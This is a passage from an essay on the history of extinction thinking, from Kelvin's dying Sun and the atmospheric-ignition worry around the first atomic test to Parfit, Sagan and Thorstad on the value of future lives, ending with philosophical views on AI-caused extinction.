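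John Perry, who had been Kelvin's assistant, pointed this out in 1895 and got an age of a few billion years without any new physics. Kelvin wasn't persuaded. He became more confident but less accurate, narrowing his estimate in 1897 to between 20 and 40 million years, probably nearer 20.

MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* calls him entirely wrong about the Sun but adds that nobody could have got it right before the discovery of the structure of the atom. This is fair to Kelvin but underrates his argument, because he was correct to say, in effect, that the Sun would soon go out if gravity was its only large source of heat. His error about the Earth is less excusable, because his caveat covered missing sources of heat, whereas Perry objected to his assumptions about the planet's interior.

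The second law still held after both corrections. Fusion is a bigger store of energy, but the Sun is still using it up. The corrections added to the known stores of energy and so changed the predicted dates. Buffon and Kelvin both expected a freeze, but the Sun grows slowly brighter as it ages. Astronomers now expect it to make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, long before the Sun burns out. Torres notes in the Salon essay that scientists still regard the heat death of the universe as our final destiny, but now place it many trillions of years away.

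### Attempts to bring the world back

The second law ruled out the return that earlier thinkers had counted on, and some people tried at once to restore it. In the same year as Kelvin's paper, the Scottish engineer William Rankine supposed that the medium that carries light through space has an outer edge with nothing beyond it. Radiant heat would bounce back from this edge and gather at certain points. A dead star drifting through one of them would turn to vapour and break up into its elements, ready to burn again. So one region of the universe might run down while another was renewed.

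Clausius answered in 1864 that no arrangement of mirrors or lenses can focus a body's radiation to heat anything above that body's temperature. If one could, heat would pass from cold to hot by itself. Rankine's mirror at the edge of space would therefore violate the second law of thermodynamics, which he was trying to accommodate.

In notes from the 1870s, Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, accepted that the Earth would freeze. He insisted that matter would produce the thinking mind again somewhere else, just as inevitably as it would destroy the mind here, but he didn't offer a mechanism. Like Lucretius, he was expressing the principle of plenitude in materialist terms.

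The best argument for a return came from mathematics. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a mechanical system with a fixed energy, confined to a limited space, will come back as close as you like to almost any state it has been in. For a gas in a sealed box, each possible arrangement of the particles' positions and speeds can be treated as one point in an abstract space. The laws of mechanics move these points like a fluid that cannot be compressed, so a small cloud of points always keeps the same volume. If we track the cloud at regular intervals, two of the resulting clouds must eventually overlap, because the total volume available is finite. Running those two backwards until the earlier one reaches its starting point shows that some later cloud overlaps the original. Some of the arrangements in the original cloud have therefore returned to it, and Poincaré showed that nearly all of them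 do so again and again.

In 1896 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used this to argue against Ludwig Boltzmann, who had tried to derive the second law from the motions of particles. If every state returns, Zermelo argued, entropy cannot always increase. Boltzmann replied that the increase is overwhelmingly probable, not certain. A gas has vastly more ways of being evenly mixed than of being separated into hot and cold, so it nearly always moves towards the mixture. It could separate again, but he estimated that for a single cubic centimetre of gas this would take a number of years with trillions of digits.

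The proof applies only to a system confined to a limited space. If the universe were such a system, human extinction would be temporary, as the Stoics believed. But galaxies are moving apart, and no known boundary confines them. Some physicists still debate whether a form of recurrence could occur in an expanding universe, but nothing observed so far gives much reason to expect it.

### Living with a distant certainty

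Buffon's frozen Earth had reached the poets early. Percy Shelley called it "the great Winter", according to BRANCH. By the end of the century the theme had a much larger audience. In H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller goes forward more than thirty million years, a figure close to the physicists' estimates, and finds a huge red Sun over a bitterly cold beach. Salon describes the planet as stripped of its biosphere, which goes slightly too far, since green slime still covers the rocks and a round black thing hops about in the shallows, but there are no people. Wells combined the physicists' fear of a dying Sun with the Victorian biologists' fear of degeneration. The traveller has already found humanity split into two degenerate species some 800,000 years from now, and people are gone long before the cold ends the remaining life.

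Bertrand Russell drew a moral from the same physics in his essay "A Free Man's Worship" (1903). He wrote that all human achievement must perish in "the vast death of the solar system", and he wrote of a "universe in ruins" as if it were the same event. He argued that because nature is indifferent to what we value, we should hold to our own ideals rather than worship its power, knowing that nothing outside us will preserve them. Darwin had found the prospect harder to accept. He expected people of the far future to be much better than those of his own day, and in his autobiography he called it an intolerable thought that they were doomed to annihilation after such long, slow progress.

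Yet nobody set up a commission on the death of the Sun. Moynihan's explanation is that the heat death, though it made writers gloomy, seemed too far off to be pressing. Even on the shortest estimates, the Sun had millions of years left, and ten million years is about 400,000 human generations. Russell made the same point in a 1927 lecture, saying that people who think they are worrying about what will happen millions of years from now are deceiving themselves.

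Distance in time is only part of the explanation. A policy is worth having if it changes what happens, and no government could add to the Sun's fuel or change the second law of thermodynamics. A possible danger can be a better reason to act than a certain one, because people may still be able to prevent it.

A few Russian writers did treat the end as a practical problem. In the 1890s Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving the Earth, and in 1895 Tsiolkovsky imagined a shell around the Sun to capture all its energy. Moynihan counts these as the first calls to escape extinction by settling space. The plans were meant to help humanity outlive a planet, or at best a star. Tsiolkovsky's shell would not help against the heat death, since it could only collect energy the Sun was already losing.

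## Extinction by human hands, from the First World War to the hydrogen bomb

Omnicide is the killing of all humans by human action. Unlike the death of the Sun, people could decide to prevent it. The theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined the word in 1959, according to Torres in Salon, but the idea is more than a century older. Moynihan traces it to the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, who was reacting to Thomas Malthus's theory that population outgrows the food supply. In Odoevsky's story "The Last Suicide" (1844), overpopulation and exhausted resources bring down civilisation, and humanity agrees to blow itself up. The story needed that agreement because no army in 1844 could have killed everyone else. The Marquis de Sade had already argued for voluntary extinction in the 1790s, but Odoevsky described how people might come to carry it out.

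After the First World War, writers no longer had to assume this consent. In September 1924, Winston Churchill published *Shall we all commit suicide?* in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine. A later collection of his essays, transcribed by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2023), gives the full text but misdates it to 1925. Churchill argued that people had always fought as murderously as their means allowed. In his account, Stone Age people failed to exterminate one another because clubs were poor weapons and the victims were scarce and could run away. Later armies were hard to feed and often quarrelled among themselves. By 1914, states could borrow enough money and organize enough people to keep tens of millions in the field, so these limits no longer held.

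He then asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings, and whether wireless might steer pilotless aircraft to a city. He was sure that laboratories in more than one great country were studying how to spread disease. He wrote that humanity now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination".

It is hard to tell how literally he meant this. Elsewhere in the essay he predicted that a war between equals would cause "an immeasurable diminution of the human race", and that a side with a decisive scientific lead would enslave the other, but both outcomes leave survivors. He also did not explain how gas, plague or aircraft would reach everyone on Earth, and in 1924 they could not have. But he had a large audience. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), supporters of the League of Nations, which he recommended as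 the only way out, reprinted the essay as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed over 250,000 copies in two weeks. People were already discussing omnicide twenty years before the atomic bomb, though nobody could yet say how it would work.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists first considered a specific mechanism for human extinction in July 1942. A small group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss whether the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller asked whether the same heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air.

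Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan, where his superior, Arthur Compton, was on holiday. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Meanwhile, Bethe did a quick calculation and found the reaction extremely unlikely.

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the physics. In the reaction that worried Teller most, two nitrogen nuclei merge and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus:

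¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

An MeV is a million electronvolts, and 17.7 MeV is about four million times the energy a carbon atom releases when it burns. But nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other strongly, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed. The danger was that a bomb would heat some air enough to start the reaction, and that the reaction would then heat the surrounding air enough to spread, and so on around the world.

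The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. In a hot gas, fast electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. If there are *n* nuclei in each cubic metre, the energy gained there per second is

½ *n*² ⟨σ*v*⟩ *Q*

where *Q* is the energy from one reaction, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to the other. The angle brackets mean an average over all the collisions in the gas. The X-ray loss also grows with the square of the density, because it depends on how often electrons meet nuclei. Density therefore cancels out when we divide one by the other, and only the temperature matters.

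Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked this out in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor", and if it fell below 1, the reaction could spread. Nobody had measured how likely nitrogen nuclei were to react when they collided, so they used the most dangerous value they thought plausible, assuming in effect that any two nuclei energetic enough to touch would react. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature.

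It did fall as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. The authors therefore asked whether a bomb could make enough air that hot. The region would have to be large, because in a small one the products of fusion would fly out before sharing their energy. A sphere of air 57 metres in radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV each nucleus has 15 MeV of energy on average, which makes 6 × 10³² MeV, without counting the electrons. A kilogram of uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits, so heating the sphere would take at least 1,200 tonnes. Less than one kilogram split in the Hiroshima bomb. In practice far more than 1,200 tonnes would be needed, because the authors estimated that at most about 1% of a bomb's energy would go into heating air in this way.

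They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they added that their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable".

The report came out thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, so it can't show how sure anyone was beforehand. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the journalist John Horgan (2015) reports that Bethe told him in 1991 that the question had been absolutely clear before the test. Wiescher and Langanke disagree, because without measurements the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible. Teller's view at the time was closer to theirs. He wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. At Trinity, Fermi had jokingly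 taken bets on whether the air would catch fire. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought it had.

Later work supported the conclusion. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters why. The measurements showed that they fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported a new computer calculation. His staff treated nitrogen nuclei as targets five times larger than they are and assumed an explosion of 375 megatons (equivalent to 375 million tons of TNT). The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. The staff also modelled a sea with more than 100 times its real share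 of deuterium, and it didn't burn either.

### Three in a million

The figure of three in a million, widely known as the scientists' estimate of the chance of destroying the world, comes from a 1959 article about Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. On Buck's account, three in a million was roughly the largest risk Compton would accept without stopping the project, and calculation put the chance slightly lower. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the scientists' own estimate. Horgan's article gives the figure as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

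Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 compares two rates of energy, which does not yield a probability. The government kept the report secret until 1973, so Buck's readers could not check this for fourteen years. Compton may well have named some limit in conversation, but three in a million should not be quoted as a result of the physics.

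The question was already public before Buck wrote about it. Soon after the war, Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that bombs were "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or sea, and he wrote an article on the subject in 1946. In his 1976 reply to Dudley, he was firmer: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

He was right about nitrogen, which either sustains the reaction or doesn't. But anyone deciding whether to allow a test also has to consider the chance that the physicists have made a mistake. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, complained to Bethe in 1946 that arguments for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later set the problem out as a sum:

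P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

A proof that disaster is impossible makes the first product zero but does not change the second. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total is then one in a million, in the same range as the limit Buck attributed to Compton. These figures are only illustrative, and a better estimate would require knowing how often careful physicists get this kind of calculation wrong.

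### The error at Bikini

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop a particle collider, takes an example of such an error from Ord and his colleagues. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020). The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Torres calls this 2.5 times the expected yield, which is correct if the prediction was 6 megatons.

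The usual explanation is that the bomb had far more usable fuel than its designers thought. It contained two forms of lithium. The designers were counting on lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They supposedly treated lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, as inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into tritium and helium, releasing a slower neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6.

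Two Los Alamos physicists, Bates and Chadwick, have rejected this story, though it is plausible and the laboratory's own internal documents repeat it. Their 2024 paper, *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirms that the designers knew little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test put its tritium production at about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the possible routes. A much better estimate was available by July. Yet when Los Alamos scientists simulated Bravo with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. At Bates and Chadwick's request, colleagues at Livermore checked this with separate codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think the real cause may never be known.

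Bravo is still an example of leading experts making a serious calculation error. The correction arguably makes the example more worrying, because for seventy years most people who wrote about the error also explained it wrongly.

Physicists got the ignition question right because they only had to show that one quantity was larger than another. Where they didn't know a number, they could use the most dangerous value and check whether the conclusion still held. Bravo's designers got the yield wrong because they had to predict its actual value from their best guesses, and an error in either direction would throw off the result. To protect people nearby, the planners needed the largest yield the bomb could conceivably produce rather than the best guess.

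Even the ignition result had less room for error than "impossible" suggests. An error as large as the one at Bravo would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The conclusion was safe mainly because no bomb could heat enough air to the temperatures at which the factor fell that low.

### Did the fear begin with Hiroshima or with Bravo?

Bravo's fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes outrage around the world. Instruments detected radioactive particles from the test as far away as India, Australia and Europe. Torres argues in the Salon essay that people began to fear extinction after Bravo. Hiroshima had made them fear for civilisation, but they saw the atomic bomb as just a more powerful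 weapon, and "almost no one" worried that humanity would soon destroy itself.

The part about Hiroshima is well supported. In 1946 leading scientists and the head of the American air force contributed to *One World or None*, one of the most widely read warnings about the bomb. The passages quoted from it in Time's *World War III Preview* are about ruined cities, hidden bombs and the survival of "civilization", and none of them mentions the end of the species.

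But some people did make the connection. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell wrote in a Scottish weekly that unless humanity acquired a little common sense, "we shall all perish". Weapons scientists were also thinking about global contamination, though in secret. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller noted that even a nitrogen fire that went out within a few hundred metres might disastrously contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, written for Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs would pollute the whole planet's air.

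The evidence from 1950 is harder to reconcile with Torres's account. At the end of January, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Within two weeks, Albert Einstein told a national television audience that if the work succeeded, radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere could make it technically possible to annihilate all life on Earth. Torres says that prominent physicists such as Einstein began to alert the public to this danger only in 1955.

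Later in February the physicist Leo Szilard explained on American radio how someone might deliberately cause human extinction. A hydrogen bomb releases many neutrons. Ordinary cobalt placed around the bomb absorbs some of them and becomes cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity about every five years. Most fallout decays much faster, so people could wait in shelters for the worst to pass. Cobalt-60 would have time to drift around the world and would still be dangerous when it came down. Szilard estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, in bombs built this way, could kill everybody. He wanted to show where the arms race might lead. No country is known to have built such a weapon.

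By 1950 the fear of extinction was public and had respectable physics behind it. Bravo then proved that fallout travels. It wasn't the first hydrogen explosion, but the government had kept the earlier ones largely secret. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an essay from the time by the Future of Life Institute, describes Bravo as the public's first real look at these tests. People no longer needed to follow Szilard's arithmetic, because they could read about fishermen who had fallen ill even though they were outside the official danger zone.

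Russell's words show the change. On 23 December 1954 he told about eight million radio listeners that "if many hydrogen bombs are used there will be universal death". In July 1955 he released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which nine other scientists had signed along with Einstein, who signed it shortly before he died. It asks readers to think of themselves as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". The Russell-Einstein Manifesto says that the world might recover within a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, but that "especially since the Bikini test" people know that bombs can spread destruction much more widely than anyone had supposed. This is almost exactly Torres's distinction between losing civilisation and losing humanity, and the signatories give Bravo, the Bikini test, as the reason for drawing it.

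The Russell-Einstein Manifesto admitted that nobody knew how far lethal fallout would spread, and said only that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly" end the human race. Torres is right that this fear became widespread among the public in the mid-1950s, but "almost no one" is too strong for the years before the Bravo test. Moynihan's date of about 1950 fits the scientists better.

### More than anyone can imagine

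The German philosopher Günther Anders asked why people who had learned all this carried on much as before. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he revised the textbook premise that all men are mortal, writing that humanity as a whole had become "killable". He thought people could now make things whose effects they couldn't imagine, and he called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire. He saw it as the opposite of the problem utopians have, who imagine a world they can't produce.

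Anders argued that someone about to kill another person may stop because they can picture the victim. This restraint weakens as the number of victims grows, because imagination doesn't keep up. He thought we can picture perhaps ten deaths and mourn one, but a bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people. He concluded that people have a duty to stretch their imagination until it catches up with what they can do.

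Anders was chiefly concerned with the people who build and use the weapons. The Parisians who panicked over Lalande's comet found the end of the world easy to imagine, but they are not a clear counterexample because they were potential victims.

Events after Bravo partly support him. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. Yet the world's stock of these weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s. Governments acted on fallout, which parents could picture in their children's milk, but both sides kept preparing for the war the manifesto was about, which was much harder to picture.

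## Why extinction came to be judged worse than other disasters

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto treated the end of humanity as far worse than the loss of three great cities. This may be because more people would die, or because nobody would come after them. Torres separates these reasons by distinguishing going extinct, the process in which people die or stop having children, from being extinct, the state that follows. Similarly, a person may dread a painful death without minding being dead, or may mind both.

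Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. They disagree about whether being extinct would itself be bad. Nobody would remain to suffer from it, so anyone who calls it bad has to explain why.

### The people who would never live

On Torres's account, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was probably the first to say that extinction could be terrible even if nobody suffered. In his *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nobody dies early or acts against their will in this case, so the crime must lie entirely in the absence of people afterwards. As a utilitarian, Sidgwick held that we should produce as much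 happiness as possible, and people who never live add nothing to the total.

Nuclear weapons made the question practical. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) imagined a war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who might one day repopulate the planet. He then imagined a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone's life being shortened. "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," he wrote. A nuclear war that ended humanity would do both, and Schell feared that people overwhelmed by the billions of deaths would overlook the loss of future generations.

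Schell described this loss in terms of a common world rather than happiness. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, and it refers to the institutions, art and knowledge that people enter at birth and leave behind at death. He also argued that the stake is in effect infinite, and that since a fraction of infinity is still infinite, we must treat a possible extinction as if it were certain. This argument proves too much, because it implies that cutting the chance of extinction from one in two to one in a million achieves nothing.

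The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), writing about new calculations that smoke from burning cities could chill the whole planet, argued that we should count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. He was replying to people who had argued that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million. Sagan assumed a constant population of about five billion, lives of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes, which gives 500 trillion people, a million times the toll of a war that kills 500 million. He added that extinction would also destroy culture and science, and much of the significance of our ancestors' lives.

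Other estimates were far lower. In 2004, Richard Posner "very conservatively" put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion (cited in Rendall), which is $1.20 for each of Sagan's 500 trillion people. McMahan (1986) brought future people into the argument over nuclear deterrence. He objected that asking whether Americans would be better "red or dead" ignored people in other countries and, perhaps more importantly, all later generations.

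The best-known version of the argument comes from Parfit (1984), who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was by far the greater one, although he believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. Most people would be right if only deaths counted. With 4.8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills about 4.75 billion, and killing the rest adds only 48 million. Parfit also counted the future that extinction would prevent. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

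The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. If the 48 million scattered survivors were bound to die out, both wars would lead to extinction.

Parfit expected utilitarians to agree that extinction is worse than other disasters. He expected the same of people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. He credited Sidgwick with calling the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. Sidgwick's own example, a peaceful decision by everyone not to have children, is a harder test of that claim, because many people who would condemn a war that kills everyone would not consider such a decision a crime.

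The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. The world wars fall outside this definition, and Bostrom called even the worst disasters of that kind "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Beard and Torres took the title of their history from this phrase.

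### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Bostrom and others built on these ideas to argue that reducing the risk of extinction may matter more than almost anything else. The argument has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live.
2. It is better for people with good lives to exist than not to, and losing such a life counts about as much as an early death.
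3. The value of a chance to save lives is the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them.
4. People can lower the chance of extinction now, and surviving the present danger secures the long future.

A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives on Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people (500 trillion ÷ 1 million), but only 8,000 lives if we count just the eight billion people now alive. Nearly all the value comes from people who don't exist yet. Critics dispute each premise of this argument.

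### Does anyone lose by never existing?

The second premise is the most open to dispute. Schell himself asked who is the victim of the crime of preventing future generations. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whose view Torres describes, held that what matters is how well things go for the people who exist. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody would be worse off, so we have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, since people who never exist cannot reject anything.

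Parfit's work contains a reply. Suppose a country adopts a risky form of nuclear energy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them or for anyone else. Choosing it still seems wrong, so an act can apparently be wrong without making anyone worse off.

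This weakens the objection but does not defeat it, because the victims of the risky policy do exist and suffer. One can believe that we owe good conditions to whoever will live and still see no reason to ensure that anyone will. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory to settle the matter. Simply adding up happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

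Others argue that being extinct would be bad for reasons that don't depend on counting the unborn. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and that singing, friendship and jokes would all disappear with us. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, the survivor lists the arts and sciences that have ended with humanity. These are good reasons to think extinction is a distinct kind of loss, but they don't quantify that loss, so the figure of 500 million doesn't follow from them.

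### Very small chances of very large gains

Multiplying lives by probabilities gives odd results when the number of lives has no clear limit. Torres reports that longtermists, who give the far future great weight in present decisions, estimate at least 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital minds running on computers throughout the universe. By that estimate, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of preventing extinction would be worth more than the certainty of saving everyone now alive. A willingness to act on such odds, which critics call fanaticism, would let anyone justify almost any project by imagining a large enough future.

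*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, replies by citing the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He thinks we know so little that it would be overconfident to put the chance that humanity survives for a billion years very high or very low. If he is right, the argument need not depend on a remote chance of a long future.

But the chance that a particular action prevents extinction may still be tiny, perhaps one in a hundred for a major treaty and one in a billion for a single donation. A billion small contributions can have a substantial combined effect, as votes do, so small odds for each contributor are not absurd in themselves. The objection is strongest against people who combine minute odds with the largest imagined populations, and much weaker against a government that could cut the risk by a whole percentage point.

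### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise that surviving the present danger secures the future. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts his opponents' ethics and their method of multiplying probabilities by the value at stake, but asks what follows if later centuries are dangerous too.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is 4*v*, the value of four centuries. An action that lowers this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *fv*/*r*.

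Sagan's assumptions make *v* about five billion lives. A reduction of one in a million in this century's risk then has these values:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected number of future lives | Value of the reduction, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 billion | 25,000 |
| 1% | 495 billion | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 trillion | 5 million |
| 0.001% | 500 trillion | 500 million |

So the original figure of 500 million requires a risk of about one in 100,000 per century. Sagan implicitly assumed this when he gave humanity the lifespan of a typical successful species, although he was writing about nuclear weapons, which no other species has. The table also shows why Thorstad thinks pessimists undermine their own case. If every century is as dangerous as they believe, making this one slightly safer achieves less.

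They can escape this if the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long life afterwards with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

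Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so soon. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but he thinks the greatest dangers come from new technology, which will keep advancing. Colonies on Mars would help against an asteroid, but much less against an engineered disease or a hostile machine that could follow people there. He sets aside the suggestion that AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This leaves a large gap in his argument, because if AI could do that, a single safe transition to advanced AI could secure the long future after all.

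*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that his conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that the risk will never fall almost to zero. The table shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk is 20% per century and a 1% chance that it is 0.001%. The reduction is then worth about five million lives on average, 200 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to be 20%. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that a constant risk might also be lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers at least ten times too high.

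In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) concedes that removing one danger is not enough if others remain. Thorstad has shown that the figure of 500 million lives depends on the prospect of lasting safety, but his critics have shown that even a modest chance of it keeps the value of reducing risk very high.

### Extinction by a superintelligence

Torres's three positions differ on how the badness of a catastrophe changes when its death toll reaches 100%. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it, so the badness levels off when the last person dies. On further-loss views, the badness jumps at that point, because being extinct is a loss in addition to the deaths. On pro-extinction views, things improve once everyone is dead, however terrible the deaths were.

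*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes a strong pro-extinction view called antinatalism, which holds that humanity ought to choose extinction even if future people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. The philosopher David Benatar defends such a view by arguing that an empty world's lack of pain is good and its lack of pleasure isn't bad. But he rejects killing and accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children.

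Torres applies this scheme to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. It might persuade everyone to stop having children, attack humanity with drones and diseases, or kill everyone instantly and without warning. The entries below for pro-extinction views follow from Torres's general account of those views.

| View | Persuasion | Violent attack | Instant death |
|---|---|---|---|
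| Equivalence | Not bad, if people choose freely | The worst possible catastrophe | Bad, if death harms the person who dies |
| Further loss | Very bad | Very bad, for two reasons | Very bad |
| Pro-extinction | An improvement | For most, a terrible route to a better state | For most, a wrong route to a better state |

Torres broadly holds an equivalence view and doubts that AI will cause extinction, but thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. It might involve suffering that other disasters don't, because the dying would know that no friends, children or strangers would carry on after them.

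Bostrom defines humanity broadly, as intelligent life originating on Earth. A machine that killed us all might fit that definition, in which case humanity would not have gone extinct. Other longtermists include only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, and the machine might or might not qualify.

People can object to an AI that would kill everyone now alive without resolving these questions. With eight billion people on Earth, a 1% chance of this means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. Some researchers put the risk much higher. Thorstad himself accepts that some work to reduce existential risk may be worthwhile even if we count only the benefits to people alive today.

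The value of future people matters more when making AI safer means giving up other benefits. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system by thirty years would make it slightly safer, but that people would die during the delay from diseases the system could have cured. Someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh those deaths against the lower risk, while someone who also counts Sagan's 500 trillion future people could accept the delay for a far smaller gain in safety.

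## The argument that artificial intelligence could end humanity

The idea that machines might displace us is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, raised it in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. His letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, was titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed Cellarius. In it, he described machinery as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than animals or plants. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

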